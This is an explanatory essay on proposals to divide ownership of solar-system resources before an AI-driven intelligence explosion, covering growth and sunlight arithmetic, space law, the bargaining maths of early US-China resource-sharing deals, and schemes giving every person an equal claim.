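# Proposals to settle ownership of solar-system resources before an intelligence explosion

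## What there is to own, and why the date matters

Almost nothing in the solar system beyond Earth has an owner. The sunlight that misses our planet, the metals of the asteroids and the ice of the Moon have so far been worth little because reaching them costs too much, so lawyers and diplomats could leave open the question of who owns them. A small group of writers on artificial intelligence thinks this may change within decades, perhaps years. They expect AI that can do scientific research to speed up technology, and then industry, so much that people alive today would see the large-scale use of space begin. Several of them have proposed deciding who may take these resources, or who will own them, before anyone is powerful enough to take them without others' consent.

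### From faster research to faster industry

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI that does AI research makes technological progress many times faster than before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, bases its case for expecting one on growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. When the paper was written, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and a model of given ability was becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, so the number of AI workers the world could run at a given skill level was rising about 25-fold a year. This growth matters little while AI can do only a small part of a researcher's job, but it matters a great deal after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning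 AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can, because AI research effort then far outgrows human effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort would grow five-fold a year for the decade after it matches the human total, a ten-million-fold increase overall. They conservatively assume that training runs can grow no larger and that AI does not speed up AI progress. They calculate that an increase of about 600-fold would be enough to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Because research also needs laboratories, prototypes and trials that cannot be hurried, they raise the threshold to ten-thousand-fold. The projected increase still far exceeds that, but the model extrapolates trends well past anything observed. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI research effort matches the human total, provided the world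 does not agree to slow down.

Putting solar collectors into orbit takes industry as well as ideas. The argument therefore depends on an industrial explosion, which is very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. Machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so adding more machines eventually leads to a shortage of workers. If robots can mine, assemble, repair and build the next factory, that shortage disappears and the industrial base can double repeatedly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months. They also expect a slow start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots, and they describe the robots of early 2025 as roughly as dextrous as a very drunk person.

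The researcher Carl Shulman defended a similar picture in an interview with Rob Wiblin, where they discussed the objection that economic growth has stayed flat or fallen despite decades of improvement in computers. Shulman answered that computers have so far done only a small share of the tasks in the economy. Historically, a doubling of computing power brought perhaps a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, and he expects that ratio to rise to one or beyond as AI comes to replace workers across the board. He also addressed the complaint that rich countries now struggle to permit even a block of flats. He argued that the rewards would be so large that some government, perhaps that of the United Arab Emirates, would allow the building, and others would feel pressure to follow. This matters for ownership because, if one willing jurisdiction is enough to start an industrial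 explosion, restraint by all the others does not prevent it.

### The arithmetic of sunlight

The Sun emits about 3.8×10^26 watts in all directions. The Earth is a small disc seen from 150 million kilometres away, and it intercepts about 1.7×10^17 watts. Dividing one figure by the other gives

3.8×10^26 ÷ 1.7×10^17 ≈ 2.2×10^9,

so roughly two billion times as much sunlight goes past the Earth as falls on it. (MacAskill and Moorhouse put the Earth's share at "two-billionths", which is about four times too high; the right figure is one part in about two billion.) Since 2^31 is also a little over two billion, an industry that already used every ray reaching the Earth would have to double about 31 times to use the whole output of the Sun.

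Humanity is far below the lower of those two levels. Shulman puts present energy use at around 10^13 watts, which would have to double about 14 times to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Harvesting 5 or 10 per cent of that sunlight would give each living person about a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so he estimates that computers as efficient as brains could supply every person with the equivalent of 50,000 minds working without pause. He estimates that using the rest of the solar system would multiply that by between a million and a billion, depending on how long it remained worth building more.

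A growing industry also has a physical reason to leave the planet, because all the energy that people use ends up as heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth would warm it by tens of degrees. Collectors orbiting the Sun avoid this because they can shed their heat into space. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of these collectors. The material to build one would presumably come from asteroids, moons or a small planet, which is why claims to matter and claims to energy tend to go together. The figure of two billion is an upper limit, since no real swarm would capture all the sunlight or convert it without loss, but losing nine tenths of the total would remove only three or four of the 31 doublings.

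The date matters because how long the doublings take depends on the growth rate. At 2 per cent growth a year, output doubles every 35 years, and 31 doublings take more than a thousand years. At one doubling a year they take 31 years, and at one every three months, less than eight. Fast growth also leaves little time to reconsider. An actor that doubles its capacity every year and has reached a thousandth of the Sun's output would reach all of it in about ten years. Whether such rates are physically possible off the Earth, and what they imply for the first to start, are separate questions. The forecast could fail at several points before then, but the people who make the proposals need it only to be likely enough that waiting for proof would mean starting too late.

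### The law in late 2026

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 remains the basic text. Its second article bars nations from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It does not settle who owns ice or metal that somebody has already dug out. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* recounts that the Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to set demanding rules for natural resources, but the biggest space powers did not join, and national laws began to address the question instead. A United States Act of 2015 lets American citizens and companies own what they extract, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners launched in 2020, likewise state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. SpacePolicyOnline's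 *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* points out that the accords apply only to governments' civil activities.

Support for the Accords has spread quickly. Vietnam became the 78th country to sign on 28 October 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *US welcomes Vietnam's accession to Artemis Accords on space exploration* (2026), and a month earlier NASA reported that nearly two thirds of the countries that signed the Outer Space Treaty had joined. China and Russia were missing from the list in Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026), and they have a joint lunar programme with its own framework. The United Nations has a working group on space resources, but 80,000 Hours describes it as slow. There is still no agreed rule for where permitted use ends and forbidden appropriation begins, which leaves industrial-scale use unsettled. A company that melts some lunar ice for fuel leaves plenty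 for others, but one that takes apart an asteroid, or fills the best solar orbits with collectors, shuts everyone else out about as thoroughly as a national claim would.

### Seizers keepers

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill uses the term "seizers keepers" for the outcome he expects if nobody acts, in which the first country, or possibly company, to grab the resources keeps them indefinitely. He thinks this is reasonably likely, and very unlikely to be the best arrangement. His reasons have less to do with the wording of treaties than with inattention. The people who could negotiate rules for space expansion do not discuss them seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion is next to impossible within 10 to 30 years. He expects that by the time they change their minds, widespread settlement of space may be only a few years away.

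He and Moorhouse find this alarming because capture could turn a temporary lead in technology into a lasting lead in resources. The winner could outgrow other countries without fighting them or making them poorer in absolute terms. They compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and still draws strength from that land after several changes of regime. Russia's case shows that territorial gains can outlast the advantage that won them. It is weaker evidence that territory brings dominance, because Russia has never ruled the rest of the world despite being the largest country.

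Dominance of that kind is called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. MacAskill thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work, might give an actor this advantage even without space resources, if only because AI labour would soon make up nearly the whole economy. The order of events therefore makes a large difference. If one actor already has such an advantage when space industry begins, everyone else gets whatever share that actor chooses to give. But if several powers are still roughly matched then, control of the Sun's output could put one of them ahead, and rules about it could keep them matched.

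People already reason this way about smaller prizes. The advocacy group FDD Action argued in *The Long View* (2026) that the United States might build a lunar base before China and still lose the advantage if the Chinese base were closer to water.

### Why act before the explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some opportunities to set rules for space will close before superintelligent advisers can help. Such advisers would presumably design better property rules than any committee could now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many problems should wait for them. But treaties take years to negotiate. Early rulings on asteroid mining may set precedents for much larger things, and the last major space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will come to dominate, because a country that already knows it has won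 has little reason to share.

The resulting agenda is deliberately loose, closer to a list of options than a design, and it does not specify how much anyone should get. The options range from outright bans on owning or using space resources, through a requirement for United Nations approval before anyone claims them, to widely endorsed norms. Any of these could be temporary or conditional. A rule might take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy has reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Missions beyond the solar system would need a high degree of international consensus. The agenda also includes presenting the case for an intelligence explosion to specialists in space law, on the reasoning that the field is small enough for a few conversations to matter.

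Discussions of solar-system resources often run together three questions: who may capture the resources, who owns them, and what an owner may do with them. MacAskill's list of open problems about allocation covers ownership and use. On ownership, he asks whether all people should receive equal shares, and whether future generations and digital minds count among them. On use, he asks whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly, and how much should remain as nature reserve. Limits on use would bind any owner, however fair the original division. He deals with capture separately, when he discusses restrictions on grabbing resources. A state could hold a licence to build collectors without owning the orbits they occupy, much as a fishing fleet does not own the sea, and a person with no rocket could own a share of the proceeds. Someone can sensibly favour a strict answer to one of these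 questions and want to leave the others open for a century.

### The proposals and the main objections

The proposals differ mainly in which of those questions they try to settle early. One would fix the great powers' shares in advance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives the example of the United States and China agreeing to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise end up ahead. Another would give claims to individuals, so that ownership does not depend on which state or company captures the resources. A third would ban unilateral capture, probably through a temporary moratorium, which would leave ownership undecided and stop any one actor from settling it by taking the resources. The last would add clauses about space to an agreement on AGI itself, where the parties would already be negotiating who may build what,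 and how fast.

All of these proposals face two objections. The first is that an early allocation might lock in today's distribution of power when people don't understand what the resources are worth or who should count as a claimant. The second is that the allocation might not last, because the leader could abandon it once it was far enough ahead. The Hoover Institution already complains that space treaties lack enforcement in its writing on the contest between the United States and China over the Moon, where the stakes are much smaller, a few landing sites and some ice.

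## Fixing each power's share in advance

The most direct way to settle ownership early is for the likely winners to agree on shares of the resources before they know which of them will win. Fin Moorhouse makes the fullest case for this in his essay on early agreements, which Forethought published in March 2026. In his main example, the United States and China agree on shares and install automated systems to check that both keep to them. He calls this an early deal and compares it to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract only before they know whether lightning will hit the house. Likewise, two powers can both gain from a promise to share only while each thinks it might lose.

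Before the essay, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argued in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that an insurance-like scheme to redistribute some of the gains from superintelligence would be to nearly everyone's advantage. They gave two reasons: nobody is sure who will create advanced AI, or where, or when, and most actors value an extra unit of wealth less the more they already have. Moorhouse quantifies the argument for two great powers.

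### What the gamble is worth

Suppose two powers each control 10 units of resources today. If they race, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. If they agree to share equally, each gets 5,000. At even odds, the race also gives each side about 5,000 units on average, so the agreement removes risk without adding resources. How much that is worth to each power depends on how much it cares about having more once it already has a lot.

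Moorhouse assumes that both care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as big an improvement as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In symbols, the utility of r units is log10(r), which makes 10,000 units worth 4 and a single unit worth 0. A power that wins with probability p then has an expected utility of

p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p.

Its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values as much as the gamble, has a logarithm of 4p, so it equals 10^(4p) units. At even odds that is 100 units, so each side should prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the race. An even split offers fifty times that amount. Since 200 units would satisfy both sides, the other 9,800 are a joint gain, which they can divide as they like or spend partly on things they both value.

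If each side is equally likely to win the race, both do better under any split between 1:99 and 99:1 than by racing. They therefore have an enormous amount to gain from a deal, and nearly as much to bargain over. This reasoning doesn't single out an even split, but equal shares are the obvious place to settle when neither side has better prospects than the other.

### What changes when one side pulls ahead

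If the leader's chance of winning is p, the race is worth 10^(4p) units to the leader and 10^(4(1 − p)) to its rival. The joint gain is the 10,000 units minus the sum of these two values.

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of the race to the leader | Value of the race to the rival | Joint gain from a deal | Does an even split suit both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
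| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | No |

If p is the leader's chance of winning the race, an even split suits the leader only while 10^(4p) is no more than 5,000. This means 4p ≤ 3.699, so p can be at most about 0.925. The same limit applies to the rival, so equal shares work only when each power's chance is between roughly 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but the leader would require more than half. At 99 per cent, the leader would insist on at least 91 per cent of everything, and the rival would be better off accepting about 0.01 per cent than racing.

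Moorhouse argues that a power that is behind would be mistaken to delay a deal in the hope that its odds improve, if both sides share the same information and reason well about it. Today's odds then already reflect everything the two sides expect to happen, so the average of tomorrow's possible odds must equal today's. The joint gain from a deal also falls faster when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move back. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance, and news over the next year will move it to either 99 or 61 per cent, with equal probability. The average chance is still 80 per cent, but the joint gain would be either 879 or about 9,690, an average of roughly 5,280, compared with 8,409 for a deal now.

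The leader may still want to hold out. If the two always divided the joint gain equally, a deal today would give the leader about 5,790 units. Waiting would give it either 9,560 or 5,120, a gamble it would value about as much as a guaranteed 7,000. The rival would get 4,210 units from a deal today, while waiting is worth only about 1,470 to it. The rival could therefore offer the leader 7,100 units now and keep 2,900, about twice what waiting is worth to it. Moorhouse concludes from this that both sides should want to deal as early as possible, whatever the odds. However, such a deal requires a government willing to tell its people that it has signed away more than two thirds of the solar system because it expects to lose.

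Moorhouse's second reason for hurrying is fairness. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that people who had no idea which place in society they would occupy, and who maximised expected utility, would choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utility. Two powers with even odds of winning are in a slightly similar position, since each has to consider how the terms would treat it if it lost. Once they know who is winning, the terms depend mostly on who can threaten whom. Moorhouse admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the powers are only partly ignorant of their positions.

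### Shares that match the odds

MacAskill, writing for Forethought in 2025, made the same comparison without a formula. He argued that a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie is much more desirable than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. He was discussing a bargain in which China would let the United States go through the fastest phase of AI research alone, and in return the United States would make credible promises to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty.

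In Moorhouse's example, this gives the United States 8,000 units instead of a gamble worth 1,585, and China 2,000 instead of one worth 6. Shares that match the odds also work where equal shares fail. If the leader has a 99 per cent chance of winning, it would rather have a guaranteed 9,900 units than a race worth 9,120, and the rival would get 100 units instead of a race worth about 1. But a power could then get a larger share by improving its odds before the signing, so negotiations on this basis could start the race they are meant to prevent.

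### Does anyone want the second half?

The argument so far assumes that both sides value resources logarithmically. If utility is instead linear, so that the ten-thousandth unit is worth as much as the first, each side values the race at its average payoff. A guaranteed 80 per cent is then worth the same as an 80 per cent chance of everything, and the joint gain from fixing shares in advance disappears whatever the odds.

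A utility equal to the square root of resources, which Moorhouse uses in a simpler example, falls between these two cases. With this utility, the race at even odds is worth about 2,550 units to each side, and the joint gain from a deal is about 4,900. That is half the logarithmic figure but still large. However, an even split suits both sides only when the odds lie between about 30 and 70 per cent. The claim that some deal would benefit both sides therefore holds even if they dislike risk much less, but the claim that they should share equally depends more on how risk-averse they are.

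The case for an even split does not depend much on what happens to the loser. Moorhouse assumes the loser would lose nine tenths of what it owns today, but the winner might outgrow it and leave its 10 units alone. In that case, with logarithmic utility and even odds, each side would value the race the same as a guaranteed 316 units, instead of 100. Both sides would still prefer an even split as long as each side's chance of winning was between about 10 and 90 per cent.

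Bostrom and colleagues give some reason to think that states could largely meet their ordinary goals with relatively few resources. They calculate that if the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings, 5 per cent of its output would pay everyone on Earth a basic income of $40,000 a year. Half the Sun's output is about a billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so a government that wanted its citizens to be safe, healthy and rich could achieve almost all of that with half the solar system, and probably with a thousandth of it. They think the value of power also diminishes for most people, who would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling nobody's.

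But some goals don't have diminishing returns. A government that wanted to create as many happy lives as possible, or to spread its ideology as far as possible, would value the last asteroid as much as the first. And a government that cared only about being ahead of its rival would see nothing to gain from sharing, because one side can rise in rank only if the other falls. The logarithmic assumption seems weakest here, since great powers already compete largely for rank.

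Valuing resources linearly rules out a deal only if both governments do it. If China valued resources linearly and the United States logarithmically, then at even odds China would insist on slightly more than half, and the United States would still do far better by agreeing than by racing for a prospect it values at 100 units. Because the side with more appetite for risk gets better terms, both sides have a reason to exaggerate theirs. If both do so convincingly, they may fail to agree even though a deal would suit them.

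### Two opinions about who is winning

Moorhouse also assumes that the two powers agree on the odds. If both are too confident, their demands can add up to more than the total available. With logarithmic utility, this takes a lot of overconfidence. When both believe they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, each values the race at 3,981 units and should still prefer an even split of 5,000. An even split fails if either side puts its own chance above about 92 per cent. With square-root utility the limit is only about 70 per cent, and two rivals could plausibly each think they have a three-in-four chance of winning.

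People who follow the contest closely disagree about it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2040 in which the United States and China agree to let each other see their computing power. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* criticises the plan. In the discussion that followed, one of the scenario's authors conceded that the argument for why China would sign becomes much weaker if China catches up, or if it fails to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The author added that the United States would then have more reason to sign, because the party falling behind generally wants a deal more than the leader does. This fits Moorhouse's figures. When the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, an even split is worth about three times as much to it as the race, and nearly 800 times as much to the rival.

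The remark about a fatal gap describes a different problem from overconfidence. A government may be modest about its chances and still not believe that it could lose everything in the contest. It would then see no reason to insure against that loss.

### If nobody wins

That government might be right. The example assumes that one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage if there is no deal. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that AI could give a present-day superpower such an advantage as a thesis that needs its own analysis. Even so, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the belief that whoever reached AGI first would seize lasting dominance became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* gives an extreme version, in which the winner gets a monopoly of almost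 infinite length and the loser's outcome is fatal.

Others are less sure. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the leader's superiority depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the intelligence explosion is, which nobody currently knows, although the extreme case can't be ruled out. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) plans for a phase in which both states have AGI, and warns that AGI may not arrive in a single event or in a way outsiders can observe. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* questions the value of reaching AGI a year or two before China and then standing by while China catches up.

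Moorhouse's example can accommodate these doubts. Suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that one side comes to dominate, that each side is equally likely to do so, and that otherwise they get 5,000 units each without any agreement. Having no deal is then worth about 707 units to each side, and the joint gain from a deal is still almost 8,600. Even if the chance of domination is only 10 per cent, the joint gain is more than 3,200 units, about a third of the total, because a deal insures each side against a small risk of losing nearly everything.

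The claim that the powers must make a deal early or never holds only if one of them comes to dominate. Otherwise, they can still bargain afterwards, when they know more about what they are dividing. If AGI arrives too gradually for anyone to notice a winner, the uncertainty that makes a deal possible would last longer, but each power could also more easily believe that it was ahead.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the winner would keep its promise. Making such a promise credible is a separate problem, and *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier discussion of a bargain in which two leading nations split the economic benefits of AGI, was mostly about how to solve it.

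### An autocrat's share

A permanent share for China would belong to whoever rules China. The ruler could have half the Sun's energy, AI systems to carry out his orders, and a treaty protecting him from the one competitor able to remove him. Most of his subjects would not have been born when the treaty was signed, and many might be digital minds, so they could not have agreed to it. Even if their lives were pleasant, they would live at the discretion of the ruler and his successors, or of the same ruler permanently if technology kept him alive. Anyone who thinks permanent dictatorship is among the worst things AGI could bring therefore has reason to dislike such a deal.

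MacAskill, who favours early deals, also wants to prevent autocracies from becoming dominant after AGI. He suggests faster AI development in democracies and targeted export controls, as well as treaties between the United States and China. These measures conflict, because export controls are meant to hold back a regime that a resource treaty would guarantee a share indefinitely.

Even without a deal, an autocracy has a chance of getting everything. If the odds are even, its expected share is half, and an even split keeps it at half. If the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, an even split raises the autocracy's expected share from 20 to 50 per cent, whereas shares that match the odds keep it at 20 per cent. Critics who fear autocracy therefore have good reason to resist equal shares when a democracy is well ahead, but less reason to resist shares proportional to the odds.

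Moorhouse thinks a guaranteed half of the resources is better than an even chance of all or nothing, for reasons that do not depend on what either government wants. A single autocrat who controlled everything could impose his own narrow values everywhere, and nobody could leave. If there are two systems, people can compare them, and each has some reason to outperform the other. Two owners can also engage in moral trade, which a sole owner cannot. In moral trade, parties with different values each give up something they care less about for something they care about more. A democratic bloc might, for instance, hand over some of its asteroids in return for a promise that the other side will never create minds that suffer.

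Moorhouse also argues from moral uncertainty that a person who does not know which values are right should be reluctant to stake the whole future on one set. If resources are divided among holders of different values, some will probably go to people with better values, and trade may improve how the rest are used.

This is a strong argument against giving one ruler everything, but as a defence of giving one ruler half, it depends on the trades that follow. People can leave only if the autocrat lets them. He will trade only if the other side has something he wants, and he might discover that he can extract concessions by threatening cruelty. The choice between a certain half and a gamble on the whole also depends heavily on which outcome one fears most. The certain half is clearly preferable if the worst outcome is a future without any free society, since it guarantees that one can exist somewhere.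 But if the worst outcome is that anybody, anywhere, commits atrocities on an astronomical scale, and half a solar system of them is nearly as bad as a whole one, the gamble looks better because it offers a real chance of avoiding them completely.

If resources were split, the half held by the United States might not stay free. MacAskill warns that democracies could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. An American victory might then also put a single ruler in charge of everything. That possibility strengthens the case for dividing resources, but it also means a division could end with two dictators.

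Limits on use would deal with part of the objection. Moorhouse suggests that early deals could restrict how owners use their resources, so that nobody could build weapons with them or commit what others regard as major wrongs. Such a treaty could give an autocrat energy and metal without letting him treat the minds that live on them however he likes. He would have to accept inspectors, which dictators usually resist.

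Two commenters on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of Moorhouse's essay, suggested alternatives to giving each power a share. One proposed that the United States and China build a single "consensus" superintelligence that aims at the good, partly because they might need such a system anyway to enforce any other deal. The other wanted them to agree not to build superintelligence until there is a broad consensus that people know how to make it safe. The joint system would leave no separate share for an autocrat to rule, but it would also give up the variety that made two shares attractive to Moorhouse, and its conception of the good would have to be correct the first time.

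### The other six billion

Moorhouse's general case for early deals is that they make the parties better off and hurt nobody else. If the United States and China divided the proceeds between themselves, the more than six billion people who live elsewhere might be no worse off than if one country won a race outright. But they would lose nearly everything they would have received under an agreement that included them. One participant in the exchange about AI 2040 expected any bargain among the powerful to shut everyone else out, since those who hold the power can agree among themselves to do so.

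Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness requires wider sharing. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI still shares the risk when somebody builds superintelligence, so she should also share the benefits if it goes well. They also point out that a sufficiently rich state sacrifices very little by being generous, and that the important thing is for it to give something. In Moorhouse's example, 0.1 per cent of the total is 10 units, as much as either superpower controls today.

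## Giving every person a claim

An agreement that gave resources to people instead of states would include those six billion from the start. If eight billion people divided the Sun's output equally, each would get almost 5×10^16 watts. That is more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and several thousand times humanity's current energy use. The main proposals for individual claims start from roughly equal shares, but differ on whether people should be free to sell their shares and how much to leave for people who do not exist yet.

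### Inheritance Day

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that humanity divide the ownership of space equally, and only once, among all living people. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revived the proposal around 2017 in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that studies emerging technologies. They call the date of the division Inheritance Day and present the proposal as one option for further work.

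They argue that civilisation serves human interests, imperfectly, because people can offer skills or capital in exchange for what they want. After AGI, human skills would be worth little or nothing, while rapid growth would bring extraordinary returns to anyone who owned capital. Most people own very little capital, so they would gain little from those returns while losing their wages.

Governments could take capital from its present owners and redistribute it. Peterson and colleagues expect those owners to resist, and they think repeated redistribution would meet further opposition because it seems to reward large families. Distributing resources that nobody owns yet avoids the conflict with existing owners. The traditional way to allocate unowned land is homesteading, in which whoever occupies and develops a plot comes to own it. Peterson and colleagues reject homesteading for space because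 rivals would waste effort racing to arrive first, without increasing what the resources can produce.

Every human being alive on the chosen day gets an equal share, and nobody gets one afterwards. Drexler wanted the title to be permanent and transferable, with people providing for their children, or for other people's, out of their own shares. A couple with ten children would have to divide their shares further than a couple with one. The rule is hard to exploit after the chosen day because nobody can get another share by having children or copying a digital mind. It is also harsh, because a child born the next day, or a digital mind created later, has no claim except what somebody chooses to give them.

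Peterson and colleagues would let each person trade part of their share immediately and keep most of it in a trust that pays out gradually, as rich parents do for children who are under age. Hardly anyone has managed capital before, let alone a piece of the asteroid belt, and gradual payments would give someone who sold the first instalment for very little more chances to do better. They cite the economist Ronald Coase, whose work implies that if titles are clear and bargaining is free, trade will put resources to good use whoever owns them first. This seems to favour letting everyone trade their whole share immediately, but it doesn't guarantee equality, since an outcome can be efficient in Coase's sense even if one person owns nearly everything.

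They concede that nobody knows how to define an equal share of space. A metal-rich asteroid and a good solar orbit are worth different amounts to different people. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, but the methods for many people quickly get complicated. They also suggest Poland's privatisation after communism as a model. The government kept some shares in the newly privatised companies, gave some to employees and passed the rest to competing national investment funds. The 27 million people who received vouchers in those funds each owned a slice of many companies instead of a particular factory.

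A fund seems the natural way to give everyone an equal share of the solar system. Astronomers know of well over a million asteroids, but that is only one for every several thousand people, too few to give each person one. A fund that owned the asteroids and the collectors could pay everyone the same amount without anyone having to decide what each orbit was worth. But the fund's managers would make most decisions about space, so they would hold much of the power that the scheme was meant to spread.

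### The claims in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China open their computing power to each other. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe who would own space afterwards. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team took this material out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find a discussion of which type of auction decides who gets how many galaxies too strange.

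Under the scheme, everyone receives tickets to space resources. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* estimated the expected value of one person's tickets at about a ten-billionth of everything humanity could ever reach. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* says holders can trade these claims for assets on Earth. The epilogue also sets aside 10 per cent of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on.

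The critic objects to the result, in which some people buy up other people's galaxies and the pre-AGI distribution of wealth becomes permanent property in space. By the critic's account, the epilogue presents a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards, as a tolerable downside of an otherwise wonderful future.

The details of this scheme are tentative. One of its writers told a reader that they had wanted to sketch concretely what solutions might look like, and that by then people should mostly hand such problems over to AIs, provided the AIs were good enough at philosophy. The scheme divides resources after superintelligence arrives in 2040, once an agreement has already kept anyone from seizing them, whereas Inheritance Day could come earlier.

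If one person in a hundred qualified for the 10 per cent reserved for altruists, and everyone shared the other 90 per cent equally, each altruist would end up with about twelve times as much as anyone else. The critic thinks people would learn what the judges counted as altruism and do exactly that. The critic also expects people who fear being poor forever to accumulate wealth rather than behave well and hope for a prize. A reward announced only after people had acted would be harder to game, but it could not have encouraged them to behave well.

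Another reader objected that many people are religious fundamentalists or secular fanatics, and doubted that they should control large parts of the universe. A defender answered that the scenario bans slavery and torture and might add a right to leave, and that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than wars of religion. A third participant asked what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful permanently, and others from copying them to prove their loyalty. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* notes that the supplement discusses both markets and votes as ways to decide which uses are harmful enough to forbid.

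Individual claims at least limit how much any one fanatic controls. An autocrat who is a party to an early deal might get half of the solar system. Under equal claims he would get one share, and would have to persuade or pay other people to give him theirs. This offers less protection if he could easily buy their shares.

### What resale does to equal shares

Suppose the world has ten people. One owns 910 of the 1,000 units of wealth on Earth, and the other nine own 10 units each. Each person receives a tenth of the claims on space and may trade them freely. Suppose they all have the same tastes, so each wants to keep the same fraction of their wealth in space claims.

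After they have finished trading, each person's share of the claims will equal their share of all wealth, with the claims counted at their market price. Let E be the value of everything on Earth and S the value of all the claims. Someone who owned a fraction w of the Earth's wealth, in a population of n, ends up with a fraction

(wE + S/n) ÷ (E + S)

of space. The result depends heavily on how valuable the claims are when people trade them.

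| Value of all claims, compared with everything on Earth | Richest person's share of space after trading | Share of each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 83.6% | 1.8% |
| Equal | 50.5% | 5.5% |
| Ten times | 17.4% | 9.2% |

Everyone starts with 10 per cent of the claims. The richest person can buy most of the rest out of existing wealth if claims are cheap, but only a few if they are worth far more than everything on Earth. Ownership can concentrate without anyone cheating or making a mistake, and the sellers gain too. If the claims are worth as much as the Earth, each poor person's wealth rises from 10 units to 110, but control over space still follows the old distribution of wealth quite closely.

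A reader of *AI 2040* disputed the epilogue, doubting that many people would sell their tickets, or even could, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of them. That objection fits the bottom row of the table, while the epilogue's rich buyers belong nearer the top.

Early prices would probably be low, whatever the resources turn out to be worth. A claim might pay nothing for decades, and buyers would have to guess whether anyone would honour it. *On Owning Galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to believe that property rights will survive superintelligence. The more people agree with that, the less they will pay for a claim and the less they will accept for their own. The earliest sales are therefore likely to concentrate ownership most, which is a good argument for a waiting period or for the gradual trust that Peterson and colleagues propose.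 But waiting helps only if claims gain value faster than assets on Earth. The richest person probably owns shares in AI companies, and an intelligence explosion would raise the value of those too.

The example leaves out people who sell because they need the money. In *AI 2040* a citizen's dividend rises, after adjusting for falling prices, from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, so few people would have to sell a galaxy to pay rent. Peterson and colleagues treat a basic income as a separate policy that governments could adopt with or without Inheritance Day. If people may sell their claims, governments have a strong reason to adopt both, because a person with a secure income can refuse a bad offer.

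### Selling to the highest bidder

A public authority could auction the resources directly instead of giving people claims to them. The United States has done this with radio frequencies since 1994. Before that, the Federal Communications Commission held hearings to decide which applicants deserved a licence, and in the 1980s it turned to lotteries for mobile telephone licences. The lotteries attracted many applicants who did not intend to run a telephone network, and many winners resold their licences to companies that did. Auctions gave licences to operators more directly, and the money went to the public treasury instead of to lottery winners.

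The lottery years were a small trial of giving away claims that could be freely resold, although people had to apply and most got nothing. The licences tended to end up with companies that had money and expertise anyway, so giving them away mainly changed who got paid for them.

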